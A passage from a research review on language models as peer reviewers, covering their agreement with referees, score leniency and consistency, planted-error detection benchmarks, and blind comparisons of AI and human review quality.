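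On a sample of 230 papers, the model's accept-or-reject decisions agreed with those based on the referees' scores barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.046). The model's threshold for acceptance was 6, and it gave nearly every paper a 6, 7 or 8, so it accepted almost all of them. The researchers then raised the threshold until the model rejected the same share of papers as the referees' scores did. Kappa rose to 0.288 with the same scores, which showed that the model had ranked the papers with some success.

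Matching the threshold requires knowing the true rejection rate, which is a minor obstacle for a conference that already knows roughly what share of papers it will accept. A bigger limitation is that the improvement was far smaller on the full pool of submissions, where kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112. By comparison, the kappa between one referee and the average of the others was 0.341. Even with the matched threshold, the model's verdicts were correct less than 59.5% of the time, the accuracy it would have had by rejecting every paper.

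The small sample was easier because Huang and Zhou had drawn about equally from most score levels, so it contained many terrible and excellent papers, while real submissions cluster around the threshold. The model's rank correlation with the referees was 0.42 on the small sample and 0.20 on the full pool. Several other comparisons also use samples with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, or a large share of orals, so the agreement they report could also be lower on a full pool of submissions.

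GPT-4o-mini reading abstracts is a weak reviewer by current standards, so these numbers are limited evidence of what the best models can do. But the threshold and the sample would affect any model's results.

### Leniency and the use of the scale

Many models are more lenient than human referees. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, referees gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the other two models gave 7.9. But leniency varies a lot between model families. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 ICLR and NeurIPS papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the referees, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored both sets of ICLR papers about half a point below them.

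If a conference takes the scores at face value, its choice of model can largely determine how many papers it accepts. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports ratings from six model reviewers on the same 150 papers. Claude Haiku rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher and Claude Sonnet 17%, while the other four models gave such ratings to between 80% and 99%.

Language models seem to be most lenient toward weak papers. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, four models overrated the papers with the lowest human scores by 2.4 to 3.2 points and those with middling scores by 1.2 to 1.7. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because papers picked for low scores include some that happened to get harsh referees, and any new reviewer, human or not, would tend to rate those higher.

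Models are lenient about some kinds of papers and strict about others, which is harder to correct than a constant amount of leniency. After the researchers adjusted each model's scores to match the referees' average and spread, all four models still rated papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than the referees did. When the researchers controlled for other features of the papers, the models also favored long titles over short ones by 0.74 to 0.91 points relative to the referees, though it's hard to see why title length should matter.

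### How far a model repeats its own scores

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can give the same paper different scores on different occasions. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, who had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6-Sol was the most consistent, giving 56.5% of the papers the same score in all ten reviews, compared with just over 30% each for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. The figure in Voss's title is therefore the share of papers whose scores did not drift. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

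Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, because a model that gives its usual score nine times out of ten would pass on only 35% of papers (0.9 to the tenth power). Studies with fewer repetitions find fewer changes. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Claude Sonnet gave two different ratings to 6% of papers when asked twice for a rating alone. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times and found that the scores differed for 40.5% of papers, and by more than half a point on the five-point scale for 22.1%.

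Staying within one point is less impressive if a model gives most papers nearly the same score. Huang and Zhou ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each of 11,513 submissions. The standard deviation of its scores for the same paper averaged 0.23 points, but the intraclass correlation between runs was only 0.417 because scores also varied little between papers. Chance therefore accounted for a large part of the differences between papers' scores.

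Averaging several runs removes some of this noise. On the 230-paper sample, the average of five runs had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the referees, up from 0.396 for one run. Averaging did not improve kappa at the original threshold, because the averaged scores were as lenient as the single scores. It also can't correct mistakes the model makes in every run.

Hatzel and colleagues found that changing the wording of the prompt affected a model's overall error much more than repeating the same prompt did, and that no prompt was best for every model. Guo found that verdicts on the same ICLR 2027 submissions differed between versions of a model, so a conference that updated its model halfway through reviewing could judge earlier and later submissions by different standards.

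### What models and referees criticize

Even when their scores match, models and referees tend to point out different weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses in both sets of reviews by meaning, into 14 themes. The models more often criticized papers for having too few comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one should beat. Referees more often raised problems with computing requirements, such as a missing analysis of how much computing a method needs.

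*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports that AI reviews more often contained requests for new experiments or analyses, while human reviews more often contained requests for clarifications and changes to the text. Nearly every weakness in an AI review came with a suggested action, compared with 69% of those in human reviews. These suggestions may help authors, but they can also leave them with a long list of extra experiments, some not worth running.

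Li and colleagues found that nearly all of their 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than referees did. For GPT-5.4 the difference was 15 percentage points. Several models devoted a larger share than referees to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper includes enough detail for others to repeat the work. The prompt explicitly asked models to consider both topics, which might explain the result for reproducibility but makes the result for clarity more surprising. One possible reason for the smaller share is that models can read confusing prose with much less effort than humans can. However, AI reviews were mostly two to three times as long as human ones, so a model could mention clarity as often as a referee and still give it a smaller share.

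Models also seem to focus more on technical validity than on novelty. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of over 1,400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, which found that human referees prioritized novelty and clarity while models prioritized empirical rigor. King and Worthington cite a concern raised by Shin and colleagues (2025) that models fail to recognize or reward novelty. A reviewer can check much of a paper's rigor from the paper alone but needs to know the related work to judge whether an idea is new. Web search is often turned off in these comparisons, which probably makes models look worse at judging novelty.

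Some points that models raise are of little use to an editor. Li and colleagues cite another study in which models were 4.5 times as likely as referees to repeat limitations that a paper's authors had already disclosed.

### Problems with using old papers

The model may not have read the same version of a paper as the referees. ICLR authors can revise their submissions in response to reviews, and OpenReview doesn't keep the original PDFs in an accessible form, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. That study used ICLR papers collected before revised versions appeared. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove the conference's decision from their PDFs, which suggests that at least some were later versions. If authors had already fixed what the referees complained about, a model would be right not to mention it, but this would count as a disagreement.

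The model may also have seen the papers, the reviews or the decisions in training. This is a real possibility for the 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions, whose reviews had been public for well over a year when the researchers tested the models. Hatzel and colleagues raise the same possibility for their data. Such exposure would make agreement look better than it would be on new papers. DeepSeek's rank correlation was about 0.4, so exposure can't have helped it very much.

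Researchers try to avoid the problem by choosing models whose training data ends before the reviews came out. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used models with cutoffs before the ICLR 2026 submission period. *Style over Substance?* requires only a cutoff before 2026, so the training data can't include the decisions but may include the submissions or first reviews, which ICLR publishes earlier. Guo instead tests for exposure by giving the model a paper's title, in a fresh session without web access, and asking whether it has seen the paper, who wrote it and whether a venue accepted it. A correct answer is good evidence of exposure, but a model that answers wrongly may still have been exposed, because training can affect its judgment of a paper that it can't recall by name.

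Recent papers pose a different problem because AI may have written some of their "human" reviews. Voss mentions an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. If so, some of the apparent agreement between models and human referees at that conference is agreement with AI-written reviews. Reviews from NeurIPS 2022, which Li and colleagues include, largely avoid this problem because they predate ChatGPT, but they have also had the most time to end up in training data.

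Past reviews can't settle who is right when a model and a referee disagree, whether about a criticism or a score. Huang and Zhou tried to get around this by comparing scores with later citations for 126 of the papers in their study. The referees' scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with citations, higher than the scores from any method using the model. The best of those methods, in which GPT-4o-mini scored five papers at a time, reached 0.38, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the referees'. After controlling for the referees' scores, its correlation with citations was still 0.30. The model's scores may therefore reflect something about these papers that the referees' scores don't, but the sample is too small for this to be more than suggestive.

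## Tests with errors planted in papers

Researchers can insert an error into a sound paper and check whether a review identifies it. Because the researchers know what the error is, they don't have to treat referees' opinions as the truth, and a model gets credit for finding the error even if most referees would have missed it. These tests don't show whether a reviewer can recognize an important idea.

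### Early tests and how referees do

For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one deliberate error each. One of their prompts included an example of this kind of error, in which a paper "proves" that searching a sorted list of m numbers takes at least √m comparisons, although binary search needs only about log m. GPT-4 found the error in 7 of the 13 papers. The eight other models they tried, including Google's Bard, found none.

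Liu and Shah counted an error as found if any of nine responses (three for each of three prompts) identified it. All six papers in which GPT-4 missed the error left out the full proof, so finding the error required outside knowledge that the claim was false. GPT-4 also occasionally labeled a correct claim as wrong.

Human referees miss most planted errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites three trials with medical manuscripts, in which referees found about two of eight errors, a third of ten, and 2.6 of nine. GPT-4's rate in Liu and Shah's test was higher, at 54%, though they called it comparable to that of referees. However, GPT-4 had much shorter papers to read and nine attempts at each.

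Kim and colleagues cite a more extreme result from a major machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw that GPT-4 could identify. That is far below the rates in the medical trials, but the rate depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to see. Most of the larger tests since then did not have referees read the altered papers, so they provide no human detection rate for comparison.

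### FLAWS and SPECS

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert the errors, which made much larger tests possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 altered papers accepted at ICML 2025 so that one key claim in each no longer held. After filtering out trivial edits, the researchers had 713 paper-error pairs. They then asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error.

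GPT-5 did best, including the planted error in its top three passages 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 20% with ten passages. A person using GPT-5's lists of ten would have to check about 26 passages for every planted error found (10/0.391), though some of the other passages might contain real errors that the ICML referees missed. All five models are now more than a year old.

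Biswas and colleagues tested complete reviews instead of lists of passages. Their benchmark, SPECS, is named after five kinds of error: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. They started with 120 papers from the 2025 AAAI conference whose source files were on arXiv. For each paper, they gave GPT-5.4 the source file and a description of one kind of error, with examples. The model returned the lines to change, the new version, and an explanation of why a referee should catch the error. They kept a change only if the quoted lines matched the source file and the altered paper still compiled.

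This produced 783 altered papers with one error each. The staged system built for AAAI-26 and the same model with a single prompt each reviewed all of them. Another model then judged whether each review had caught the error. A catch counted only if the review identified that specific error and the judge quoted the passage where it did.

| Kind of error | Where the problem lies | Altered papers | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
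|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | the paper's problem, contribution or main argument | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | clarity and organization | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | baselines, metrics or reading of the data | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | equations, proofs or algorithms | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | the paper's place in earlier research | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
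| All | | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

For each kind of error, the "matching stage" is the part of the system that looks for it. For most kinds, the final review did at least as well as the matching stage, because other stages caught some of the errors it missed. The exception was significance, where the matching stage found 82 errors and the final review named only 69, so the review left out at least 13 that the matching stage had found.

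Biswas and colleagues don't establish why. One likely reason is that the final review condenses the findings of five stages, which can turn a specific complaint into a vague one that the judge doesn't count. Another is that the system's check for unsupported statements removes claims about other people's papers, which are hard to support from the submission alone.

Two people also examined a sample of 35 planted errors. They agreed that 22 were valid errors that a referee should raise and that nine were too minor to mention, and they split on the other four. They agreed that a referee should raise only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. A good referee could therefore have left out many errors of these two kinds, which partly explains their low detection rates.

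### How much depends on the model and the prompt

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles and had four models review each one. The articles were published in 2026 by 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst caught 17.0%.

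Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found an even wider range. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. When they gave each model one sentence asking for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt with detailed checking instructions raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

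The prompt also determined whether a model used its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it run code and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it read each astrophysics paper, ran no code, and found 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%. It still never downloaded a cited paper to check its contents.

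Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the models' training data already covered more of that literature.

OpenReviewer, the model trained on 79,000 expert reviews, found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 1.7% in machine learning papers, the field its training reviews came from. It is much smaller than the other models, which may explain most of the gap in results, but training on reviews evidently didn't teach it to find errors.

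*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 ICLR 2026 submissions with 145 planted errors. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each paper, so a reviewer could always find the error by cross-checking. For example, an abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5× when the results gave 2.25×. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check.

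Alharbi also gave the models some papers without their figures. The models were supposed to write "not assessable" on the review form in that case, but half of these reviews described the missing figures anyway. When the figures were supplied, the models detected errors less often and gave higher scores, and neither model reliably caught an error by comparing the text with a figure. Newer models may well do better, but editors shouldn't take a confident description of a figure as proof that a model has looked at it.

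Scores depend as much on the difficulty of the planted errors as on the choice of model. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first planted errors in ten psychology papers, but these errors were too easy and the models scored close to the maximum. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. On the final set of 100 errors, GPT-5.5 found 71 and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Gomenyuk (2026), in a news report for the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a test on clinical studies in which language models found methodological errors better than people did. Opus 5.5 scored 99%, so the test can no longer distinguish the strongest models.

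### Are demands for major revision false alarms?

Hamroun also had the four models review the original articles, without planted flaws. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun interprets this as low specificity, meaning that the models flag sound papers as flawed.

The articles had already passed editorial review at leading journals, but the models' recommendations for them varied widely. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles. Another did so for all 200, so its recommendations could not help an editor tell the articles apart.

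A demand for major revision can't be false in the way that a factual claim such as "this equation is wrong" can be. Referees at selective journals routinely ask for major revisions, and a model told to act as a referee may do the same. Publication also doesn't show that different referees would have been satisfied. In the NeurIPS experiments, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, so a model that behaved like a new referee would object to many published papers.

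In the study described earlier, experts judged 908 individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals and rated most of them correct. Many of the 605 reviews therefore probably contained reasonable criticisms but gave them too much weight. That would still be a serious fault in a system that recommends decisions, but a smaller one in a system that only gives authors comments.

Zubeldia and colleagues also checked individual criticisms of unaltered copies of their 30 papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and mathematical criticisms made up half of all the false ones. These figures exclude tentative criticisms, which were removed in an earlier step. The software that checked the mathematical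 criticisms was also part of Skepthical, which may have favored that system.

### What a flag is worth

When a model flags a submission as containing a serious error, the chance that it is right depends on how often the model flags flawed papers, how often it flags sound ones, and how common serious errors are.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submissions, 60 (6%) contain a serious error. The model flags 60% of these, or 36 papers. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 940 sound papers, or 94. The editor therefore receives 130 flags, of which 36 (28%) are correct. The 870 papers without a flag include 24 with a serious error that the model missed.

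In general, if p is the share of papers with a serious error, d the detection rate and f the share of sound papers that the model flags, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Papers with a serious error (p) | Detection rate (d) | Sound papers flagged (f) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60% | 10% | 28% |
| 6% | 90% | 10% | 36% |
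| 6% | 60% | 2% | 66% |
| 1.5% | 60% | 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% only slightly increases the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 10% to 2% more than doubles it. This is because a flag multiplies the odds of a serious error by the detection rate divided by the wrong-flag rate (d/f), which is 6 in the first row, 9 in the second and 30 in the third. If a model flags every paper, d/f is 1 and a flag doesn't change the odds.

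Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of criticisms that are false, which differs from the share of sound papers that are flagged. For example, a review of a sound paper might make nine correct but minor criticisms and one false claim that the main theorem fails. Only 10% of its criticisms are false, but the editor is still told that a sound paper has a serious error.

Real values of p are hard to find. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports a search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics papers on arXiv. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had an error that meant reworking a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, the share was 1.46%, or only two papers. Gehrunger mentions that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which could explain a fall. If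 authors remove the errors that models can find, flags from a similar model become less trustworthy, because p falls and the remaining errors are ones such a model tends to miss.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this question in *Beyond Imitation*, which tested the same systems on planted and real errors. They had a model map the claims and evidence in each of 257 machine-learning papers, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the paper's main claims. Their own reviewing system, which wrote four reviews of each paper, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims. Detection rates generally fell with distance from those claims.

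For real errors, they used a dataset that Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had prepared for testing models as quality checkers. It contains papers that were withdrawn from arXiv by their authors with a comment explaining why. The system's reviews named the stated error in only 16% of the papers, or 26% if a similar concern was enough. The three other systems they tested named the stated error in between 2% and 9% of the papers.

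Part of this drop comes from the papers' subjects and the way matches were scored, rather than from how natural the errors are. Most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning. The comments can also be too vague to match against a review. One mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9, so a review that questioned the proof of Lemma 9 didn't count as an exact match.

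Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. When people rated 50 of the planted contradictions, they judged that 34% didn't fit with the sentences around them, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A planted contradiction also usually conflicts with something elsewhere in the paper, since the rest of the text still describes the original result. When authors make a real mistake in a lemma, they build the rest of the paper on it, so the whole paper may be consistent. Real errors are also ones the authors missed, despite having every reason to look for them.

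Omissions are particularly hard to detect. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a careful referee would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Nothing in the remaining text is wrong, so a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

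Some faults cannot be detected from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures in research produced by AI systems. Auditors with only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing, since half the cases were sound and half faulty. Access to records of how the research was done raised accuracy to 81.5%. Reviewers could not close that gap by reading papers better, but a conference could ask authors for code and logs.

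Detection rates also depend on the mix of errors. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If the kinds that models miss are also the common ones, a detection rate of 71% on such a test could be much higher than the rate on real papers.

### Using a model to judge whether a review caught the error

Hundreds of reviews are too many to check by hand, so these tests generally use a language model to decide whether the planted error appears in a review. Human checks suggest this works fairly well. Two people who examined 40 of the verdicts in SPECS agreed that 39 were right, although with a sample this small the true accuracy could be as low as about 87%. Alharbi rechecked 63 verdicts and agreed with 92.1% of them.

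A judge can be more accurate on reviews that didn't catch an error than on reviews that did. Teo and colleagues tested theirs on reviews of unaltered papers, where the correct answer was always that the review hadn't caught an error, and it was right 99.9% of the time. But when their system had caught an error, the judge recognized this only 86.8% of the time. A reviewer that named every error in a single review would therefore score about 87% with this judge, so the benchmark somewhat understates detection.

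Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than a human check, because models can make the same mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges. All three agreed on 93.5% of verdicts, but a person checked the verdicts for only one paper.

Language models usually write the planted errors as well as look for them, which can distort comparisons. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the errors for astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write those for machine learning. Several systems detected more errors in machine learning, but Gemini's errors may have been easier to find, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the field.

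## Blind comparisons of the quality of human and AI reviews

A review that names an error can still be poor if the point is hard to find or the authors can't tell from it how to fix the error. To compare whole reviews, researchers ask a judge to read human and AI reviews of the same manuscript, without saying which is which, and to rate them or pick the better one. The judge may be an editor or another language model, and the result depends heavily on the judge's preferences.

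### Claude against paid referees

King and Worthington's study of October 2026 compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that reviews academics' drafts before journal submission. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which King directs, created the service. Specialists choose the referees from other universities, and the service pays them well and may hire them again if they do well. Referees read the whole anonymized manuscript and write at least a page and a half of advice on revising it, but they don't have to say whether a journal should publish it. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

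King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews (ten manuscripts had two). Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the *matched* condition, it received the same instructions as the referees and had no tools. In the *tuned* condition, it had a prompt written for it and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the study, this prompt told Claude to start with the two or three most important problems, leave out pleasantries and padding, and cite only work it had found online.

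The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than Claude. It compared each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order, so neither review won.

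GPT-5.5 also scored the reviews from 0 to 10, overall and in seven areas. Claude averaged 8.7 overall and the referees 6.0. The largest gaps were in two areas where a referee can lose points by saying nothing:

| Area | Referees | Claude, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 4.73 | 9.55 |
| Figures and tables | 2.95 | 7.57 |

新智元 reports that many of the human reviews didn't mention the figures, though some of those referees may have had no complaints about them. Claude's lead on sources came largely from web search, since without it Claude won only 62% of the comparisons in that area. Claude's lead was smaller in theory, framing and communication, but it still won 92% of the comparisons in each.

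Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. They didn't know that a model had written one review in each pair, and they hadn't read the manuscripts. GPT-5.5 favored the AI review essentially every time, so its agreement with the editors (87%) is just the share of judgments in which they chose the AI review, although 新智元 finds it striking that the editors agreed with one another less often (80%). The editors could only agree with one another on pairs that more than one of them judged, so the 30 judgments cover fewer than 30 pairs, and perhaps only ten.

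Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections to the study. One is that almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range that includes purely qualitative work. Another is that a language model generated the areas on which GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and nobody compared them with areas that people had chosen independently. This matters less for the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made without scoring the areas separately. The third, which seems the most serious, is that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. An editor who knows neither the manuscript nor the field can judge whether a criticism is clear and plausible, but often not whether it is right.

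### Two medical comparisons that seem to disagree

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, both in medicine, with opposite results. In the first, the BMJ Open study mentioned earlier, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found that referees did better than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

In the second study, *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected, along with 77 human reviews. They generated 41 AI reviews using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, in which a model searches the web and works on a task for several minutes. They used one standard prompt to request a thorough review of methodology, data integrity, clinical relevance and manuscript quality, by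 the standards of a high-impact cardiology journal. Two investigators then rewrote all 118 reviews by hand into a single format, removing bullet points, "Strengths/Weaknesses" headings and other typical signs of AI writing.

In a study by Zancanaro and colleagues, two editors who didn't know where the reviews came from scored them from 0 to 2 on each of seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The paper reports that AI did better on five qualities: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. It leaves out comprehension of the manuscript, where the AI lead was also statistically significant (p = 0.031) and had stronger support than the lead on conclusiveness (p = 0.043). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons. The evidence for balance and precision is much stronger.

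The two studies probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. The BMJ Open study compared the points that reviews raised, while the cardiology editors rated qualities of the finished review. A review with four relevant, well-explained points could get full marks for focus, balance and conclusiveness even if the referees together raised ten. The models also differed. The cardiology study's AI reviews came from three companies' products in a mode designed for long research tasks, while the BMJ Open study's came from ChatGPT alone.

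BMJ has started its own comparison of human and AI reviews. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues plan to assess reviews of 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, measuring their quality and how much of the manuscript they cover. In preliminary results, one editor rated 25 reviews by five older models and ten by human referees. The models scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70 out of 5) and on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). These reviews covered only five submissions, so the result could easily change.

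### Judges like long reviews

The preference for longer reviews at NeurIPS 2022 held even when the extra text was useless. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues padded ten reviews from 200–300 words to 600–850 words by repeating instructions and pasting in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either an original or a padded review on a seven-point scale. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Padding also raised the ratings for each quality, including how well the review showed understanding of the paper.

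Length may therefore explain why a judge prefers AI reviews, which tend to be long. King and Worthington tested this by keeping only the 44 pairs in which the two reviews were of similar length, and Claude's review won in all 44. The size of the gap also suggests that length is probably not the whole explanation. Padding raised scores by 0.56 points on a scale that spans six points, or about 9% of the range, while Claude's lead over the referees was 27% of the range on a different scale. This comparison is rough, since the judges also differed.

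King and Worthington's response to the concern about length bias is convincing for GPT-5.5's choices, but less so for those of the three editors, who judged too few pairs for anyone to repeat the check. In the cardiology study, the investigators standardized the format of the reviews but did not match them for length, so length bias could explain some of the AI reviews' lead.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors are biased toward positive reviews of their own papers. On average, authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance 4.65 and reviews that recommended rejection 3.24, even though the researchers had matched the two groups of reviews on ratings from people who weren't authors. A lenient model could therefore do well in a survey of authors. This is less of a problem for rapidPeer's high ratings, because its referees don't have to give a verdict.

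### A model judging another model's review

GPT-5.5 might prefer Claude's reviews because they sound like its own writing. To test this, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style without changing their arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Rewriting may have blurred some of the referees' more specific points, which would hide a small benefit from style but could hardly hide one of nearly three points.

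They also had Claude and GPT swap roles as reviewer and judge. Across 416 comparisons, AI reviews beat human ones more than 90% of the time whichever model judged, so a judge's bias toward its own model family can't explain the result either.

These checks can't rule out that the two models share an idea of what makes a good review. Both might reward a review for covering every area, when an experienced editor would prefer a single decisive objection. Rewarding coverage would be fair in this study, because rapidPeer asks its referees to be comprehensive, but a journal editor deciding on a paper might want something different. The former editors' choices are the best evidence that people share the models' preference, but they cover very few manuscripts.

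Claude may also have seen some of the older papers in training, along with published versions that had fixed the original problems. To check for this, King and Worthington compared scores by year of submission. Without web access, Claude averaged 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026. If it had been relying on memory, its reviews of the older papers should have been clearly better. The tuned version of Claude could also, in principle, find the published version of an old draft online.

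The same problem is worse in the cardiology study. All 40 manuscripts, including the rejected ones, have since been published, and the models had web access. Finding an accepted paper on the journal's own website would have revealed the decision.

### Reviews that read well and misjudge the paper

GPT-5.5 made its overall choices from the reviews alone, so a fluent review full of false statements could have won. King and Worthington addressed this in part by giving GPT-5.5 the manuscript along with the reviews. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

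Second, they split the reviews into separate claims and had a model check each one against the manuscript. It marked a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, such as robustness checks in Section 5 that a referee had said were missing. The model marked 152 of 956 assessments of the referees' claims as wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 for Claude (5.5%). It found at least one wrong claim in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of the AI reviews.

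The checking model seems reliable. A person reviewed 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked one of Claude's claims as false. The researchers also planted 258 false statements, made by changing a few words in true ones. The model caught all of them and rejected none of 258 true statements.

This audit used the matched AI reviews, which were written without web access, so the error rate was not measured on the reviews that won 132 pairs. For the tuned reviews, King and Worthington checked 651 citations that had a standard identifier and found that every cited work existed. In a sample of 100 citations that could be assessed, 99 were relevant to the point they supported.

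The audit is good evidence that Claude described the manuscripts more accurately than well-paid referees did, but describing a manuscript accurately is easier than judging it well. A reviewer can describe a paper's method correctly, ask for sensible additions, and still miss that the method can't answer the paper's question. In Hamroun's test, even the best of four models missed about 40% of the planted flaws. To find out whether Claude's criticisms were right and important, King and Worthington would have needed specialists to read each manuscript and assess the criticisms one by one, as in the study of Nature-family papers described earlier.

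Better-written reviews also don't necessarily come with better verdicts. In the cardiology study, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on most qualities but matched the journal's decision no more often (67.5% against 68.3%). The AI reviews recommended against publication for only 12 of the 20 papers that the journal rejected. The referees' majority view matched the journal's decision on 23 of 32 papers (71.9%), compared with 27 of all 40 (67.5%) for the AI reviews. That comparison slightly favors the referees, because the researchers left out eight papers on which the referees' votes were tied, and those were probably among the harder ones.

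*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* reports that referees initially recommended rejecting 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. An editor could not have used either model to decide which papers to reject, however good its comments were.

For the ophthalmology manuscripts, the referees recommended major revision or rejection in 96% of cases, ChatGPT in 70% and Gemini in 33%. The verdicts of Hamroun's models look less harsh given how routinely referees demand major changes.

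### What journals might do with AI reviews

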